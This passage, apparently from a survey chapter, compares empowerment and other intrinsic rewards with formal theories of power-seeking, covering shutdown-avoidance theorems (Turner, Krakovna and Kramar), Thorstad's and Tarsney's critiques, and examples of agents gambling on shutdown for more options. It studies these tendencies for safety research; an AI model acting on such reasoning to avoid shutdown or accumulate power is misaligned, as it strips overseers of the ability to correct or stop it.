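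The empowerment agents clearly varied their behaviour less, but they differed from the occupancy agents in planning as well as reward. In the arena, the occupancy agent maximised a long-run total with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and chose greedily, which can leave an agent stuck at a local peak. A fairer test would give both agents the same planner. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a framework that would help, in which different intrinsic rewards share the same methods for learning and choosing actions. The occupancy principle also directly rewards varied behaviour, so scoring higher on variety is little evidence of which agent would be more useful.

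In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) found a similar contrast when agents couldn't see from a distance whether food was available. On a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, the occupancy agent often switched between them, while the empowerment agent tended to stay around one. Moreno-Bote helped develop the maximum occupancy principle and worked on both comparisons.

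### Entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement-learning agents already receive something like the occupancy reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent maximises

𝔼 Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(A | sₜ)],

where r is the task reward. The entropy term keeps the agent from settling on one way of acting too early. If r is always zero, this is the occupancy principle with β = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used this equivalence to train a simulated four-legged robot with an existing maximum-entropy algorithm and no task reward. It learned to stay on its feet, walk, and sometimes jump and spin.

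The bonus rewards varied actions whether or not they have varied effects, so the noisy and quiet rooms tie at 2 bits. It can still draw an agent toward states with more available actions, but this depends on a detail of the formula. Some methods instead penalise the agent for departing from a default policy, using the KL divergence. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the bonus becomes

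H(A | s) − log(number of actions available in s).

The bonus for matching the default policy has a maximum of zero in every state, including death, because a dead agent matches the default perfectly by doing nothing. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent this bonus as its only reward, it soon died.

### Curiosity

A common curiosity reward is the surprise −log₂ p(outcome | action), which averages 4 bits in the noisy room and zero in the quiet one. Another is information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent in the corridor already knows how the rooms work, so its information gain is zero in all of them. If it knew that each button in the quiet room led to a different state but not which button led where, there would be 24 possible arrangements, and learning the right one would yield log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits in total.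 After that, the agent would gain no more information from the room, but its empowerment there would still be 2 bits.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which control and knowledge conflict. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, at an unknown time, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then leaves the display off. Play mode lets the agent choose the digit on the display, whose colour varies at random. It doesn't reveal in advance whether the alarm will ring, but the agent notices if it does.

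Play mode is provably optimal under empowerment, because the agent controls the digit, and under surprise, because the colour is random. Inspection is provably optimal under information gain for any discount factor between 0 and 1. If the alarm is never going to ring, an agent that maximises empowerment therefore never learns this for certain, although a single action at the start would have revealed it.

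Noise can also mislead agents that seek information gain. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know a television is showing random static may watch it forever, looking for a pattern. The agents in the alarm example avoid this because they know exactly how the display works. A real agent with a learned world model has to discover which parts of its surroundings are noise.

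### Having options and using them

Skill discovery rewards effective empowerment from a given start. In 2016 Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced Variational Intrinsic Control, which maximises I(Z; S_end | s₀), where Z is the skill's label, s₀ the starting state and S_end the state where the skill ends. It also learns how often to choose each skill. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019, chooses evenly from a fixed list of skills and maximises

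I(Z; S) + α H(A | S, Z).

Here S is any state the skill visits, and the second term is an entropy bonus for varying the actions within each skill.

From the corridor, an agent can produce six distinguishable endings: four in the quiet room, one in the dead end, and one in the noisy room. The 16 noisy states count as one ending because the agent can't choose among them. The best set of skills reaches all six endings equally often and conveys log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so one skill in six takes the agent into the dead end. An agent that moves to the room with the highest empowerment always enters the quiet room. Once there, it scores 2 bits whichever button it presses, even if it always presses the same one.

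Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, while skill discovery, the occupancy principle and entropy bonuses reward it for using them. Causal entropic forcing is like empowerment in this respect, because its force depends on the paths open from the present state, regardless of how many the system later takes.

In another of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, a mouse could lure a cat away from some food by running around an obstacle. The occupancy agent ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time, although the other direction was equally available.

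A reward for using options can still lead an agent to gather food or avoid death, because the agent can't use options it doesn't have. But a reward for having options gives it a reason to acquire control even if it never uses that control. The formal theory of power-seeking also concerns the options an agent has, since its central measure, POWER, describes how well the agent could achieve many different goals. Attainable utility preservation concerns them too, and penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve.

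## Power in formal theory: the ability to achieve many goals

An empowerment reward gives an agent a reason to seek control for its own sake. Most worries about power-seeking AI concern agents that seek control only as a means to some other goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't make them once it is off.

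In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would help achieve many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If both are true, people can partly predict what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal.

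Defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals leaves open how many goals make a wide range, and what it means to have more power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether the tendency to seek power could come from the structure of an agent's environment. Sceptics had suggested that people who worry about power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

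### POWER

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal as a reward function that gives every state a number. Their measure, written in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · 𝔼[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn from a reward prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions an agent might have. V*(s, γ) is the expected return from state s under the best policy for R, and 𝔼 averages over the prior. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them to add up to one. POWER is therefore the average reward per step, from the next step onwards, of an agent that pursues its goal perfectly.

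Suppose that, under the prior, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state can never leave, so it gets the same reward forever and POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state, it picks the better of two rewards. Both rewards are below x with probability x², so the larger one has density 2x and mean ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. With n lasting choices, POWER is n/(n + 1). An agent with no choices still receives some reward, so its POWER is 1/2 even though its empowerment is zero.

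A choice adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay in the state it chooses. If the agent can visit the second state but must return immediately, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

These differences can be modest, as the can-collecting robot shows. If its reward depends on its battery level instead of cans, with the same uniform prior and γ close to 1, a flat battery has a POWER of 0.5. Full and low batteries both have about 0.70, since the robot can get from either to the other. But for 5/12 of the reward functions, the best policy is to run the battery flat and leave it there.

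POWER also depends heavily on the prior. If the prior puts reward only on the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. To claim that some states are more powerful in general, Turner and colleagues needed an argument that works for every prior.

### Counting permutations

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order:

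| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. In each case where the ghost is best, swapping its value with the cherry's gives a case where the player survives, and swapping it with the apple's gives a different one. The exact values don't matter as long as they differ.

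Turner and colleagues call the set of all such permutations an orbit and compare the permutations to voters. Their general argument concerns two sets of futures, A and B, where B contains a copy of A, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every future in A into a future in B.

1. Take any reward function under which the best future in A beats the best future in B.
2. Swap the rewards of the same pairs of states. B now contains a future worth as much as the best one in A used to be.
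3. Each future in A is now worth what its copy in B used to be, so none is worth more than B's old best.
4. B therefore beats A under the new reward function.
5. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Each permutation that favours A has its own partner that favours B.

B therefore wins or ties under at least half of the permutations. This reasoning doesn't require uncertainty about the agent's goal, because it applies to the permutations of any single reward function. It also works for reward priors.

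### What the theorems establish

If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under at least half of the permutations of any prior with bounded rewards. This holds at every discount factor. Under somewhat stricter conditions, an action that leads to the larger set of futures is also at least as likely to be optimal. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room containing a vase will tend not to smash the vase immediately, because doing so would remove options.

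Exact copies are hard to find in most environments. The results about shutdown need less symmetry, but they assume γ = 1, meaning that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Temporary rewards don't affect this average, so the agent only has to choose which cycle of states to end up in. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which is a one-state cycle the agent can't leave. If the agent can reach other states where it could stay forever, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the permutations. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

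POWER barely differs between states that a far-sighted agent can move between freely. With rewards between 0 and 1, two states that can each reach the other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The decisions that matter for such an agent's POWER are therefore mostly ones it can't reverse.

Optimal agents don't always seek POWER. In one small environment, an agent can move to a state with three long-run options or to one that leads more directly to two of the same three. The first state has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3, with uniformly distributed rewards), but moving there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest the other move reaches the best option sooner.

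All these theorems assume a finite, fully observed environment and an exactly optimal policy. They also require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which irregular randomness can prevent. "Most" means most permutations, counted equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice because designers try to specify good reward functions.

### Agents that are not optimal

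Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of options, A, to another, B, if permuting its parameters, such as its rewards, can always turn a choice from A into a choice from B. If n different permutations do this without ever producing the same parameter setting twice, then at least n settings favour B for every one that favours A. If B has 500 times as many options as A, the settings that favour B can therefore outnumber those that favour A by 500 to 1.

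Many procedures pass this test. In the Pac-Man example, suppose an agent chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It dies half the time if the ghost is worth 10 or 5 and never if the ghost is worth 0, so no permutation makes death more likely than survival. Similar results hold for an agent that samples a few outcomes and takes the best, one that only tends to prefer better outcomes, and even one that always picks the worst. We can therefore infer little about an agent's motives from the theorem, which depends on how many outcomes lie on each side and whether the agent can be steered towards them. An agent that goes left regardless of its parameters isn't retargetable.

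The tendency can also reverse, depending on whether rewards are attached to actions or to outcomes. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. An agent that chooses its first action by comparing rewards for the actions themselves will tend to pick one of the four fatal actions, whereas an agent that compares rewards for later outcomes will tend to climb down, because most of them lie beyond the ladder.

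Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are usually more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards outside that room made no difference. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room for a key worth more than a sword elsewhere, but leave for the sword if their values were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for the same reason.

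### A planner that sees H steps ahead

A receding-horizon planner can show these tendencies without being optimal. Turner and Tadepalli consider an exhaustive search that aims for the best screen it can reach after 1,000 steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so the search leaves the room under most reward functions. The same counting argument applies to any planner that looks H steps ahead and picks the best final state it can predict.

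However, the planner ignores options beyond its horizon. Suppose an agent can switch itself off permanently or walk through a one-step corridor to a choice of nine rooms, where it can stay. The rewards are independent and uniform, and the planner adds them up over H steps without discounting. It chooses the corridor with the following probability:

| Steps considered | Probability of choosing the corridor |
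|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 82% |
| No limit | 90% |

If the corridor takes at least H steps to cross, the probability is 50% no matter how many rooms lie beyond it. This matches Turner and colleagues' result for γ = 0, where an agent that considers only the next state has no bias towards options when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

Adding an estimate of the last state's value can make the rooms affect the plan again, but only if the estimate reflects them. A critic normally learns values for one task, so if someone changes the rewards and keeps the old critic, the planner may still head for whatever the old task rewarded. The counting argument then has to cover both the planner and the process that trains the critic.

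An agent with an imperfect world model can only plan to use the options its model includes. Turner and colleagues describe a model-based agent that can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. On the right, two actions each lead to a different permanent state, and an astronomically large number of other actions all lead to a third. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, the right side has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that learns its model by acting at random will almost certainly never find those two actions. The right side is then worth only 1/2 to this agent, so it does better to go left.

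To account for this, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows, not the best that exists. An agent that knows nothing scores 1/2. Once it can reach the three easy states, it scores 3/4, and with all five it would score 5/6. The agent can therefore gain power in this sense just by improving its model. A model can also predict options that don't exist, which might lead a planner to give up real ones.

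The counting argument therefore still applies to a receding-horizon planner that isn't exactly optimal, as long as the options are within the horizon or the value estimate reflects them. Exact symmetry is unlikely to hold in a learned model with noisy predictions, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. The planner also discards most of each plan, so it may not reach the outcomes it tends to aim for.

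### Goals that come from training

Training shapes an agent's goals, so they are unlikely to be random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers whether the argument still works for such goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Usually many goals meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so it could have learned to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

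Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new state, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down or do something else. Its training says nothing about the rewards here, so permuting them produces other goals that fit the training equally well. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal under some goal.
2. Choose another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. If the discounted number of visits is more than one, this state must have a lower reward than shutdown, or the agent would have gone there.
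3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
4. If n states meet the condition in step 2, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it.

At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The value of n depends on the discount factor γ. Among states where the agent can stay once it arrives, the condition holds for those up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, but only for those one step away at γ = 0.5.

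The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, and the conclusion about trained agents assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. CoinRun is some evidence against the second assumption. After the coin moved, the agent still headed for the end of the level, which it would have had no particular reason to do if its goal gave arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states. This suggests that training favours goals resembling whatever worked before. Such goals might still lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but counting permutations can't establish how often.

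### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion that matters most for existential risk. Even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also requires that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, a stronger claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

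He points out that resisting shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower people. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that even agents with random desires are biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. Thorstad adds that Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

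Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 99 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and the alternative is the nine rooms from the earlier example. By the same counting, 99 out of 108 permutations, or 92%, favour entering Dreamland. Designers could then keep agents out of trouble by offering them thousands of harmless states.

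One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are nearly identical and value them similarly. If so, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what agents will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. The theory takes the list of states as given, so it can't determine which differences between states an agent will care about. The maximum occupancy principle has a similar problem with how designers list actions.

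Thorstad also objects that the number of permutations favouring an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder would create many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An agent with a reasonable ability to learn values might likewise have little chance of acquiring most permutations of its goals.

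This objection seems right about the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which contain no model of learning. Krakovna and Kramar add one, but they assume that each goal is equally likely, which Thorstad disputes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how training generalises, and more theorems about permutations won't resolve it. An empowerment reward avoids this particular dispute because the designer supplies the motive deliberately.

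### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility over the final outcomes. Its utility function is random, with every permutation of utilities across outcomes equally likely. The distribution doesn't exclude any region of possible utilities, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

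At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney defines power as having a wider set, and considers four ways to make this precise. The table shows what each one implies for an agent choosing between two positions:

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, plus more | More likely than the other |
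| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | Almost certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, plus more | At least as likely as the other |
| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | More likely than the other |

Survival roughly fits the first row. The only outcome open to a dead agent is that of doing nothing, which a living agent could also choose. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second row if they help with every goal. An agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain this kind of power.

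Most real choices don't fit any row, because each action closes off some possibilities and opens others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could solve this. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If the agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, it prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position a random agent tends to choose depends on which kind of utility function is more common.

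POWER can rank every pair of states only because it assumes a particular prior over rewards. With independent uniform utilities, the two positions in this example tie, each with an average value of 0.6. A different prior would rank one above the other.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, largely avoids the problem because no position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Small changes to the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have many rivals and seeking power often has serious drawbacks.

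This gives Thorstad part of what he asks for, a reason why agents with very different goals might pursue extreme power. But the reason is weaker if the agent already expects a very good outcome or if the attempt would require giving up too much. It also doesn't answer Thorstad's bank example, since an agent might object to the means. Tarsney acknowledges that aversions to particular actions would weaken his results, and he doesn't argue that real agents will have random goals.

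One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he does not specify the exact conditions. Turner and colleagues also have no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others.

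## Where empowerment and formal power agree and where they part

If empowerment and POWER always ranked states in the same order, rewarding an agent for empowerment would amount to training it to seek POWER. They do agree in the simplest case, where an agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes and stay there forever. Its empowerment is log₂ k bits, and with independent uniform rewards its POWER is k/(k + 1). Both increase with k, so they rank such states in the same order.

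Each doubling of the number of outcomes, k, adds one bit to empowerment but less and less to POWER. POWER is 0.67 for two outcomes, 0.89 for eight and 0.99 for 128. The best of eight random rewards is usually close to the maximum, so another 120 outcomes can't improve on it much.

### Risking shutdown for more options

Suppose an agent can keep eight safe options or take an even gamble between 128 options and permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues judge an action by the average POWER of the states it might lead to, and an agent can average empowerment in the same way. The gamble leads to either 7 bits of empowerment or none, an average of 3.5, while the safe choice gives 3, so an agent maximising average empowerment would gamble. An agent maximising average POWER would play safe, because the gamble leads to a POWER of either 0.99 or 0.5, an average of about 0.75, while the safe choice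 gives 0.89.

An agent that maximises empowerment takes this gamble whenever the chance of success is above 43%, while one that maximises POWER takes it only above 79%. A bigger prize widens the difference. A panel of 300 switches that the agent can set in any pattern offers 2³⁰⁰ outcomes, or 300 bits, so the empowerment maximiser would accept a 98% risk of shutdown to get it. The POWER maximiser would not accept a risk above about 22% for any prize, however large.

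An agent with one particular goal might choose differently. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the original gamble is the better choice for about 21% of reward functions, mostly because shutdown has a high reward or none of the eight safe options does.

Whether POWER ranks the safe option above the gamble also depends on the reward prior. If each state instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, eight options will almost certainly all be worthless. POWER then ranks the gamble higher too.

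| Measure | Eight safe options | Even gamble: 128 options or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 3 | 3.5 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| POWER, one state in a thousand worth 1 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

Under this prior, POWER still can't exceed the average value of the best reward in the environment, so it levels off, but only after thousands of options. An agent with a goal that few outcomes would satisfy has good reason to keep collecting options, and empowerment is the better guide for it. The comparison of 3.5 bits with 3 doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

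### Where the agent ends up and how it gets there

Turner and colleagues instead criticise n-step empowerment because it takes into account only the state the agent is in after exactly n steps. They describe two kinds of environment in which this gives odd results.

In the first kind, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. For example, a shuttle leaves a depot for any of four stops and has to return on the next step. From the depot, the driver has 2 bits of empowerment over one step, none over two, and 2 again over three, and the value keeps alternating as n grows. With uniform rewards, POWER converges to 0.65 as γ approaches 1, because the shuttle spends half its time at the depot and half at the best stop.

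The second kind is about choices along the way. Suppose a restaurant offers two starters and two main courses. With set menus, soup comes with fish and salad comes with steak. With free choice, a diner can also have soup and then steak, or salad and then fish. Either way, the diner has two possible states after the first course and two after the second, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But if each dish has an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, the better set menu is worth 1.23 on average, while the best free combination is worth 1.33. POWER is also higher with free choice for any γ between 0 and 1.

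Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the channel capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states could fix these problems. The restaurant would then score 1 bit with set menus and 2 bits with free choice. The shuttle's score would not fall to zero on its return, because the sequence includes where it has been.

The random horizon that Ji and colleagues use solves only the first problem. It gives the shuttle about 0.97 bits at γ = 0.95, approaching 1 bit as γ approaches 1. But their measure still depends on only one later state, so both restaurants score γ bits.

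Turner and colleagues nevertheless consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because it is based on the optimal value of a state. Turner also judges POWER the better measure in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The shuttle and restaurant examples are good reasons to avoid the n-step version of empowerment, but not versions that include the whole path.

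### A guaranteed minimum reward

Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment would motivate behaviour that helps with many goals. In October 2026 Ji and colleagues proved a version of this hypothesis for environments with finitely many states.

In their setting, an agent in state s has a set of skills and doesn't yet know its reward function. It then learns the rewards and chooses the skill with the highest expected reward. The rewards are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same variance for every state, so the prior is even-handed. Let J(s) be the reward per step that the agent earns on average, over all the reward functions it might receive. Then

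J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I(Z; S₊) is the effective empowerment of the skills. The formula uses natural logarithms. With information in bits, J is at least about 0.34 times the effective empowerment. The guarantee is strongest when the skills reach the state's potential empowerment.

The proof has four steps:

1. Compare any one skill with a random choice among all the skills. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two.
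2. Both earn zero on average over the prior, so the better one earns half the average gap between them.
3. This gap is large if the skill leads to very different states from the random choice.
4. Mutual information can only be large if skills differ in this way, so high mutual information guarantees a high J.

Because rewards average zero, the highest J that any set of skills could achieve is γ times POWER under the same prior, if the definition of POWER is extended to rewards without an upper limit. The theorem therefore also guarantees a minimum POWER for states with high empowerment.

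The guarantee can be far below what the agent earns. Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward equal to the number of states, so that splitting a state in two doesn't change the distribution of returns. If only the outcomes count as states, and not the starting state, an agent that can choose between two certain outcomes earns 0.80 on average, while the theorem guarantees 0.34. With 64 outcomes, it earns about 19, while the theorem guarantees only 2.1. Ji and colleagues found that the guarantee is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

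#### More empowerment can mean less reward

A minimum that rises with empowerment doesn't imply that the more empowered of two states has the higher J. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two outcomes with certainty with one that can aim for any of three. The second agent hits its target with probability 23/30 and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random. It has less empowerment than the first agent (0.57 bits against 1 bit) but a higher J (0.95 against 0.80).

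This reversal depends partly on the scaling of the rewards, which vary more with three outcomes than with two. If the variances were equal, the first agent would earn slightly more. But if the second agent hits its target 85% of the time, the reversal no longer depends on the scaling. Its empowerment is then 0.83 bits, still less than the first agent's, but its POWER with uniform rewards is 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the first agent. Occasional misses lose a lot of information but only a little reward, because the agent still gets something wherever it lands.

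#### Many outcomes can be almost the same

The theorem also does not extend to continuous spaces. Suppose a robot can place a cup on any of 1,024 spots, all within a millimetre of the same point. If it can tell these spots apart, its empowerment is close to 10 bits. But if the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the rewards at the best and worst spots differ by at most 0.002 points. Allowing infinitely many spots makes empowerment infinite without raising this limit. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen for any reward that changes smoothly with position.

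Differences between outcomes may also be irrelevant to every goal the agent could have. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 numbered rooms, all equally good for every goal under the prior. A guest who can choose any room has about 10 bits of empowerment but gains nothing from the choice. Ji and colleagues show that with an uneven prior, the guaranteed reward shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance that the prior gives to any combination of rewards. In the hotel this variance is zero, so the guarantee disappears. Under the same prior, the extra rooms would correctly add nothing to the guest's POWER.

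Thorstad's Dreamland contains a large network of harmless states. If an agent's possible goals treat those states as identical, the states add nothing to its POWER, but they add to its empowerment as long as the agent can distinguish them. Offering many harmless options might therefore attract an agent more reliably if it maximises empowerment than if it has an ordinary goal.

### From attaining goals to having control

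The theorem of Ji and colleagues derives a minimum reward from empowerment. Conversely, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) derives a minimum for empowerment from a person's ability to attain goals.

A person has one of N possible goals, and a robot influences what the person's actions do without knowing which goal it is. Heitzig and Potham proposed measuring the person's power by the probability that the person would attain each goal if they pursued it. In the simplest version, the measure depends only on p, the average of these probabilities. It resembles POWER, except that it uses how the person would actually behave instead of the best possible policy.

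The link between attainment and empowerment is goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment,

where B is a minimum calculated from attainment. Each inequality has a simple explanation:

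- If people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome, so the outcome must carry information about it.
- The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
- Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could convey, so the person's actual behaviour can't convey more.

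For goals that can't be attained together, and with p at least 1/N,

B = log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With two goals that the person attains 90% of the time, B is 0.53 bits. With four goals that the person always attains, it is 2 bits. A person who can reliably attain many different goals must therefore have high empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't imply that the person can attain any goals at all.

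#### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms. The robot can make the person's controls either operate a board of seven switches or open the doors, but not both. The person has three steps.

With the board, the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait. These eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't attain any of the four goals. With the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. These 13 possibilities give only 3.70 bits, but the person can attain every goal. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board, and adding switches or steps can make this preference arbitrarily strong.

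This version of empowerment covers the whole sequence of states, but the usual version, which covers only the final state, gives the same ranking. After three steps, the board can be in 64 positions (6 bits), while the person with working doors can be in five places (2.32 bits).

POWER can also get this wrong. If every board position and every place had an independent uniform reward, a far-sighted person would have a POWER of 0.99 with the board (128 positions) and 0.83 with the doors (five places). POWER favours the doors only when the prior reflects that the person cares about rooms and not switches, so replacing bits with rewards wouldn't help in this example without knowledge of the person's goals.

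#### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation has a different weakness. Suppose a person with two possible goals attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, and the other 10% of attempts fail in the same way for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose the robot swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

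Empowerment doesn't change either, because the same outcomes are still available. POWER would also stay the same, because the best policy after the swap is to use the other control. Only a measure based on what people would actually do can detect the problem, which would go away if they learned the new controls.

#### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The person took one action, and each outcome was a possible goal.

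The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.75, so they put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order. The same state ranked highest on both measures in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% to a coin flip.

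These figures don't measure how well empowerment predicts attainment. The rank correlation between empowerment and B was lower, at 0.58, so the two put about 79% of pairs in the same order. In this simulation, B gives the same ranking as POWER under a prior that puts all the reward on one randomly chosen outcome, so 0.58 is also the rank correlation between empowerment and this form of POWER.

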